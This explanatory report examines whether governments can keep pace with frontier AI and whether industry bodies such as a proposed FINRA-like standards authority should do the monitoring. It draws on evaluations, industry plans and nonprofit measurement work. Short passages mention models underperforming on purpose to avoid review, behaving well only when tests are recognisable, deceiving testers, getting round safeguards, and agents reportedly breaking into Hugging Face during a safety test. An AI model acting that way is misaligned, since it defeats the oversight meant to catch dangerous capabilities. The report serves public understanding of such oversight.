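# Can governments keep up with AI, and should industry do the monitoring?

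## What it means for a government to keep up with AI

AI companies release more capable systems every few months, while legislatures and public agencies usually need years to write a law, hire people who can apply it and bring a first case. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whether a government is keeping up depends on what it is expected to do. People often treat three separate jobs as one: monitoring AI systems, setting standards for them, and enforcing those standards.

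### Three jobs, and how soon each has to happen

Monitoring means finding out what AI systems can do, how companies build them, how people use them and what goes wrong. Setting standards means agreeing on written specifications, such as how to test a model or report an incident. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Enforcing means making companies comply, for instance by fining them or stopping a release. In car safety, a laboratory that runs crash tests is monitoring, a committee that writes the test procedure is setting a standard, and an agency that orders a recall is enforcing.

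A new model that is good at finding flaws in software could help companies repair their products, but it could also help criminals break into them. Anthropic announced a model much like this, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models but is not a regulator, had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people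 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The results of that monitoring went out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version of the same model in mid-May. The newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a different simulated attack, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. A monitor therefore has to test a model before release, while defenders still have time to patch their systems, and test it again whenever the developer changes it.

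A standard has a slightly longer deadline. AISI designed its own tests, and another laboratory could choose a different network, number of attempts or computing budget and get results that can't be compared with AISI's. A standard would fix those choices, and might also specify what a developer must do once a model passes a given threshold. To be useful, it has to exist before the next such model arrives, which means within months. Formal standards take much longer. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo comparing companies' safety policies with risk-management standards, describes international standards as approved by a recognised body after a consensus process and updated every few years. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains that one international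 standard on AI risk management took four to five years. At that pace, a standard begun in the week of the Mythos announcement would appear in 2030 or 2031. A single agency or industry group can write a specification faster, though with fewer parties supporting it.

Enforcement has to be ready on the day of release. Someone must already have the authority to delay the model or restrict it to vetted customers, because a later ban does nothing for the systems that attackers have broken into in the meantime. With Mythos, Anthropic decided against a general release, which an enforcer would otherwise have had to prevent. The US government then intervened twice by mid-July to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls these interventions "improvised regulation", from an administration that had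 publicly championed deregulation.

So a government can be quick at one of these jobs and slow at another. Britain had detailed measurements of Mythos within weeks, but the institute that produced them had no power to act on them. The US government acted within months, but without a settled procedure that a developer could have read in advance.

### What an evaluation is

AISI's tests are examples of model evaluations. In an evaluation, a tester gives a model tasks, runs it several times under fixed conditions and scores the results. Policy depends on such tests because nobody, including the developer, can reliably predict what a model can do from its design. A rule against releasing models that can take over a company's network unaided is hard to enforce without a test for that ability. The companies' own safety policies also depend on evaluations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety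 Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve companies that had published protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models.

An evaluation can understate what a model can do. AISI let Mythos process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt at the network attack. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the model would probably have scored higher with more computing power. Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could complete it. Developers therefore often give the US government's testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Outsiders with only the public product cannot run the same test.

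Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Failures are also hard to interpret. The April version did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A law that attaches consequences to a score has to allow for the score being too high or too low.

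### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Well before frontier models existed, legal scholars were describing the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The standard collection is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that the gap is widening because technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. He expects some problems to fall under rules that no longer fit them and others to have no meaningful oversight.

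One of his examples is American air-pollution law. Congress tied legal requirements to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, applying the requirements as written would have been absurd. An AI law that named a particular test or score could become outdated in the same way, and much sooner.

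Marchant lists nine remedies, including faster rule-making, laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, compulsory periodic reviews, independent institutions devoted to a single issue, and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Self-regulation is also on the list, so the idea that industry should take on part of the work is at least as old as the book. But most of the other remedies would leave the job with the state, so a person can accept that law is slow, however the lag is measured, without accepting that companies should do the monitoring.

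Collingridge's dilemma is an older and rather different worry. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control gets harder because firms invest in the technology and customers reorganise their work around it, which gives both reasons to resist any change.

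Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that could legislate in a week would still not know, early on, what to forbid. Monitoring helps people learn about harms sooner, but it does little to make a technology easier to change once it is widely used. If banks and hospitals already rely on a model when a harm is discovered, someone needs both the legal power and the political support to intervene.

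*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is real but doesn't stop regulators from controlling risks. Rich democracies did clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Civil aviation became extraordinarily safe, helped by a limited number of technically competent operators and wide agreement that the risks needed controlling. Regulators did best where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, and struggled with technologies whose capabilities were "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined".

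Frontier models seem to belong partly in each group. A break-in through an unpatched flaw is a familiar harm, and after testing Mythos, AISI recommended familiar precautions: installing security updates, controlling who has access, and keeping logs. But Mythos also has many other abilities, and nobody has a full list of them. According to the article, late control counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

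### Who could do the watching

Four kinds of organisation already do some of this work or could take it on.

Industry bodies get their money and expertise from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to advance safety research and support common standards (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to add a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government oversight and whose enforcement powers are still unspecified (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nonprofits such as METR, which are independent of both industry and government, test models or review companies' safety practices.

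Government institutes such as AISI test models with public money but do not regulate. AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name more than once. Regulators, by contrast, are public bodies with legal powers over companies.

| Kind of watcher | Who funds it | What it can see | What it can compel |
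|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum, the planned SAFA) | Member companies | Whatever members agree to share | Only what members have agreed to, unless a law backs it |
| Independent nonprofit (METR) | Varies; often donations and grants | Public models, plus any access a developer grants | Nothing; its influence comes from publishing |
| Government institute (AISI, CAISI) | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, where developers agree | Nothing by itself; it can inform officials who have powers |
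| Regulator | Taxpayers, or fees from the firms it regulates | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Whatever the law allows, such as documents, fines or a halt to sales |

The regulator looks strongest in the table, but a legal right to information is of little use without the staff and computers to analyze it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that regulatory agencies largely lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models independently, and rely instead on what developers report or on access they grant voluntarily. It adds that agencies cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry's, or compel wholesale disclosure of training data and safety test results.

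By May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it did so under agreements with the developers. Government politics can also affect an institute. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

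People who have thought about these trade-offs tend to end up in one of four positions:

- Industry, or a body that it funds, should monitor frontier models and set the standards for them, because the companies have the access, the staff and the speed.
- Independent nonprofits should do the monitoring, because they can build up technical skill without answering to either the developers or the government of the day.
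- Governments should do it themselves and with legal powers, because only a state can insist on seeing what a company would prefer to hide.
- Companies should not write the rules that govern them, at least without strong outside checks, because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

Actual proposals often mix these. In the summer of 2026 the heads of three frontier developers each published a plan, and all three wanted outside scrutiny of models before release. As Axios summarises them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that can block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision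 of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later be required for entering the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum under American leadership, which would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

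## The case for industry-led monitoring

Of the three plans, Hassabis's relies most on industry, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken up a modified version. Its supporters argue that a monitor needs models to test, computers to test them on, skilled staff and the freedom to change its methods quickly, and that industry can supply all of these sooner than a public agency. This argument doesn't require anyone to trust companies more than governments.

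### Access, money and speed

A developer can test a model during training, with safeguards on or off, and can ask the engineers who built it about odd results. Outsiders usually get access shortly before release, if at all. So the developer is normally the first to learn that a new system can do something dangerous, and may be the only one who knows for a while.

Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit in the simulated network attack. A developer can raise that limit on its own machines, but a public institute has to find the money first.

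Governments also have difficulty hiring. Base pay for most US civil servants is capped at just under $200,000 a year, far below what AI companies offer experienced researchers, while a private body can pay market salaries. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that industry should fund the monitoring body because the body would need "world-class technical talent" and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

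Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. Chris Meserole says one international standard took four to five years. Hassabis wants tests that change about every three months, so the body he proposes would have revised them 16 to 20 times in that period.

Supporters also expect people who understand the systems to write more workable rules, and they can point to the US government's improvised interventions in the summer of 2026. In June the government used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes two and a half weeks of negotiations over the models' return, with no established protocol to follow.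 Anthropic and OpenAI, which had also changed a release at the government's request, both called the measures excessive. The lack of a protocol is better evidence for the supporters' case than these complaints, which prove little because companies usually object to restrictions on their own products.

Of these advantages, access, computers and staff matter most for monitoring, and speed matters most for standards, but none of them gives anyone the authority to stop a release. A law or a contract could give outsiders access, so the need for access doesn't mean that a company, or a body it funds, has to do the monitoring. A developer's early knowledge is harder to replace, because someone inside usually has to notice a problem before anyone outside can ask about it.

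### The soft-law argument

Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston and Adam Thierer, three American policy researchers who favour light regulation, made a general version of this case in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), before frontier models existed. Hard law means statutes and regulations that courts enforce. Soft law is everything that shapes conduct without being directly enforceable, including agency guidance, codes of conduct, certification schemes and best practices that officials, companies and campaigners agree on.

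Hagemann and his co-authors argue that the pacing problem has already made soft law the usual way of governing new technologies in the United States, and that this is mostly a good thing. An agency or an industry group can revise a guideline as soon as it learns something new, while a statute written too early can lock in a mistake for decades. They cite the Department of Transportation, which published voluntary guidance for driverless cars in 2016 and replaced it a year later without waiting for Congress. They accept that, because soft law is informal, outsiders may find it hard to see how anyone reached a decision or to challenge it, and officials can pressure companies to do things that the law would not let them order.

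The soft-law argument is a fairly persuasive answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because soft law lets people act on weak early evidence and change course easily. It is weaker support for leaving monitoring to industry. In the driverless-car case, a government department wrote the guidance, and binding rules remained possible. The argument supports flexible rules regardless of who writes them, and a government institute such as CAISI could also issue them.

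### Hassabis's plan, step by step

In July 2026, Hassabis published his plan for what he calls a Standards Body. He told Axios that he ideally wanted it running before the end of the year.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class". Laws have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Benchmark scores come later, but they are a better measure of what a model can do and would identify one that became dangerous with less computation. But somebody has to run the benchmarks on models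 that may turn out not to qualify, and a company that wanted to avoid review could make its model underperform. Hassabis expects companies to want the label for its prestige. Models below the thresholds, whether from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

Developers of frontier models would submit them for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The plan sets no minimum review period. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other severe dangers, and federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. For agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, testers could look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep their own systems secure and spend enough on safety research.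 These measures centre on a model's release. Hassabis mentions self-improving systems as a coming risk, but he doesn't say whether anyone would review a model that a company used only internally.

The body would update its tests perhaps once a quarter, dropping benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. AISI's experience suggests this pace is sensible, since models went from solving none of its expert-level hacking exercises to solving most of them in about a year. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the developers, and later build "held-out" tests that the developers never see. A developer that knows the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, so that the model learns to do well on the test and not much else. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because a model could learn to behave well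 only in situations that resemble the test. Until the held-out tests existed, the body would have to trust the companies to act in good faith.

Industry would provide most of the money. To counterbalance that, Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, he told Axios. They would include winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and would serve alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects.

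Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when it had met that standard. A private body could not impose the requirement alone, so Congress or an agency that already had suitable powers would have to. The requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. It could stop an American company from selling access to an unapproved model, but would do much less to restrict weights already published abroad. Foreign competition makes this limit a practical concern. In the same week as Hassabis's essay, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive OpenAI and Anthropic systems.

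The most drastic part of the plan would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis does not specify what would trigger the slowdown, how anyone would check that every developer had slowed down, or whether competition law would allow it.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis compares his proposed body to FINRA, and most later versions of the idea keep the comparison. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms.

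Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, requires them to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, so it does not need a yearly budget from Congress and sets its own salaries.

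Its board must have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small, medium-sized and large firms so that big Wall Street banks cannot fill them all.

FINRA examines its members every one to four years, depending on how risky a firm looks, and opens further examinations after complaints or tips. Its rules require firms to hand over documents and staff to testify when it asks. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion generally ends the firm's brokerage business, because a firm legally needs membership to do that business.

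The SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts its own rules, but most cannot take effect until the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. By law, the SEC has 45 days from publication to decide, which it can extend to 90, or to as many as 240 if it opens formal proceedings. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it inspects FINRA's work. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

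Even if the whole arrangement could be copied, it would be too slow for AI in two ways. An examination every few years is too infrequent for a developer that releases several models a year, though it suits a brokerage whose business changes slowly. An industry body that revised its tests each quarter could also hardly send every revision through a review lasting up to 240 days. A federal supervisor would probably have to approve the procedure for changing the tests and let the body set the individual tests.

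### From a federal plan to a private one

In early summer the large developers were asking for more federal involvement. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law that built on state laws such as California's SB 53 (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The federal law would then have overridden state laws.

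The Trump administration was also working on something close to Hassabis's idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. In July the proposal was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the president had not yet reviewed it. Claims Journal reports that it would have given both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, since banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies about improvised government orders. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, and what the SEC's role would be. The last question is a serious one because the SEC knows securities markets well enough to supervise FINRA but has no comparable background in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

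A draft executive order for a public-private body then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

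In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He also wanted companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before he published the essay. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

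OpenAI still supported legislation. In the same week it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI therefore considers a private body compatible with a legal duty. But the plan the three companies were now preparing no longer depended on the government.

### What SAFA would do

That plan is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李 lists four planned tasks:

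- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what the companies' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

Each of these would fill a gap. Two auditors who examine the same company today may follow different methods, and nobody certifies either. A common format for incident reports would help outsiders compare, for example, the reported case in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during a safety test with similar events at other companies. A promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone specifies the tests, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power.

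Whether SAFA would test models itself is still undecided. Some members of its working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to the testing it already does. They have not agreed on how to divide the work, so developers could face two sets of similar tests. Alternatively, SAFA could end up mainly writing standards, while CAISI and private laboratories do the measurements.

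Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, though their later models could qualify. Some in the industry worry that the arrangement could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel".

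It is also unclear who would run SAFA. The people under discussion included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Appointing independent scientists would improve SAFA's technical judgment, but they could act on that judgment only if the founding companies gave them control of budgets, publication and access to models.

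By early December 2026 the companies had not announced a launch. The government had returned to the subject but had not taken up the supervisor's role. A federal task force adopted its charter in mid-October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Six companies, including SAFA's three founders, have promised under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Unless SAFA moves very quickly, the companies will choose those auditors before it has set any qualifications for them.

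### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

The industry already has a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose record gives some idea of what companies can do together without a regulator. Four companies founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The industry-supported non-profit has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

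Much of the Forum's published work explains how companies carry out and interpret safety tests. One technical report covers "frontier capability assessments", which test whether a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways, or help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. The Forum calls the report a snapshot because the science is changing so quickly. Reports like this are useful to a smaller developer or public agency designing its own tests, and could later form the basis of a formal standard. They don't certify that any company follows the practices they describe.

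The Forum also helped set up an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers, with more than $10 million in initial commitments from companies and philanthropists. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (such as ways round their safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access), and new capabilities that could endanger the public. If one company discovers a trick that gets dangerous biological advice out of its model, the others can check their own models before the trick spreads.

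That agreement is the best existing example of industry's advantage in learning about problems early, since companies are more likely to tell each other about an unpatched flaw than to publish it. But the public can't see how much they share or how quickly they act on it. The Forum also took about 20 months after its founding to announce the agreement. An industry body can avoid the delays of legislation and still be slow, because competitors have to agree on what to share.

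SAFA would go further than the Forum by certifying auditors and perhaps running tests. According to 李, a person who has worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body. Whether this criticism applies to SAFA depends largely on what happens when a company fails a test or refuses to take one.

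### What the FINRA comparison loses without a supervisor

Stan reports that the three companies based SAFA on FINRA, but their plan leaves out the SEC's role. The table compares SAFA and FINRA with Hassabis's original proposal.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all US brokerages, by law | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
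| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Undecided |
| Outside control of its rules | The SEC approves most of them and can change them | Federal oversight, in a form still to be settled | No government oversight |
| Penalty for refusing | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | Not specified |

Without a law behind it, a standards body depends entirely on its members' agreement. If SAFA gave a model a bad result a week before a planned release, the developer could release it anyway and, at worst, leave SAFA. Its departure would also hurt SAFA more than the closure of one of 3,000 firms hurts FINRA. If three founders split the costs equally, SAFA would lose a third of its budget when one left.

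The SEC also protects people who don't take part in FINRA's decisions. When FINRA proposes a rule, investors and small brokerages can take their objections to the SEC, a public agency that can reject the rule. A start-up that thought the thresholds SAFA set favoured SAFA's founders would have to complain to SAFA or sue. If FINRA misses misconduct, the SEC can investigate the brokerage directly, but nobody has a comparable duty to check SAFA's work.

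A private standard can still gain some force. Banks could buy only from developers that meet it, insurers could charge other developers more, and a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations also need measurement standards, a way to report failures to those affected and a duty to fix those failures. SAFA could provide the standards and perhaps the reporting. It could also make the duty a condition of membership, but that would not bind companies outside SAFA.

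As reported, SAFA looks more like FINRA's forerunner than like FINRA. In the early 1930s, American investment bankers had a code of conduct under the National Industrial Recovery Act, which lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck down the act in 1935. The industry set up a voluntary association, the Investment Bankers Conference, to continue the work. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let such associations register with the SEC and discipline their members under its supervision. A year later the Conference became the National Association of Securities Dealers. Firms could stay out, but members could deny them the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokerages in 1983.

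## The case for independent nonprofit monitors

SAFA, the planned industry standards body, would depend on its founders for money and access to models. A nonprofit with its own donors can start testing any model sold to the public without asking a company's permission or waiting for a legislature. It can pay more than the civil service, and political turnover needn't interrupt its work. It also has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to exaggerate good results or hide bad ones.

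Nonprofits have already influenced how companies manage risk. METR worked out a way for developers to tie safeguards to measured capabilities, so that a model with more dangerous abilities would need stronger protection. METR notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. So a body with no legal power can set a standard that companies follow. It is less certain that such a body can stay independent, because it often needs models and computing credits, and sometimes money, from the companies it studies.

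### What they measure

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks what goes into AI systems, such as chips and money, and tests what the systems can do. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer using a tenth of the computing power that triggers a legal duty would reach that threshold in about a year and a half. Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but its work could inform them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the example of estimating how many developers a computing threshold would affect. Some of its work needs no cooperation from developers, because satellite images and building permits reveal a lot about a data centre. In March 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

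METR measures how long a task a model can complete, where "long" refers to the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it mostly pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

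P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's "time horizon", and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on one four times as long.

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, which is not true of most jobs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do everything an office worker does in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can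 now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Because METR publishes its data and code, outsiders have been able to check its method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks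 that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A government could reasonably use the trend to decide how often to review its rules, but it shouldn't make a legal duty depend on whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 30.

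METR also has trouble keeping up. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every important release. Its list of missing models has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so few were left that were hard enough to test the best models.

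Stanford University's AI Index provides a broader, annual review. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary in *A view from DC*, the 2026 edition found that the gap between the first- and fourth-ranked models, on a rating scale based on people's votes, fell from 97 points in 2023 to fewer than 25 now. This implies that the top model's expected share of a head-to-head vote against the fourth fell from about 64% to about 54%. Almost every leading developer publishes detailed results on capability, but reporting on safety and other areas of responsible use "remains spotty". An annual report is too infrequent to provide timely warnings about new models, but it can show which results companies routinely leave out.

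The Index also counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, using two public databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm or near-harm, mostly from the press, and anyone can submit one. Its entries range from deepfake scams to fatal accidents. The 55% rise in reports could mean AI is causing more harm, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. The database also misses incidents that companies keep to themselves.

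MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs shared tests that let buyers compare products. Its AILuminate safety benchmark, launched in December 2024, uses 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child sexual exploitation. Half of the prompts are secret, like the held-out tests that Hassabis wants. Software rates the answers, and the model gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand. MLCommons is less independent than METR because its members include AI companies, but a common test prevents each company from choosing the test that suits it best.

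### Regulatory markets

Companies don't have to act on any of these measurements. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to give private monitors authority in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Every AI developer would have to hire one and follow its rules. The regulator would decide how to meet the government's target, perhaps with its own testing software or a system for handling complaints.

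The government would supervise the private regulators instead of the developers, and could revoke a regulator's licence if its clients missed the target. It wouldn't need to know which test was currently best, because the regulators would compete to find cheaper and less burdensome methods. A private regulator could also work in several countries and adapt its service to each government's targets, which would help a developer that sells one model everywhere.

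In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that the arrangement won't always work. It requires a government that can state and measure the outcome it wants. This is feasible for injuries from driverless cars and much harder for a model's contribution to political polarisation. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, argued in 2024 for a regulatory market in AI testing companies. The full scheme is still a proposal, and California has probably come closest to it.

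### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that joined would get protection from certain lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored a bill on similar lines in California, SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the bill changed. Under one of the 2025 versions, a developer would have gone through these steps:

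1. The state attorney general designates a private certifier for three years, after reviewing its plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act autonomously.
2. The developer applies to the certifier, which assesses the model against its own requirements.
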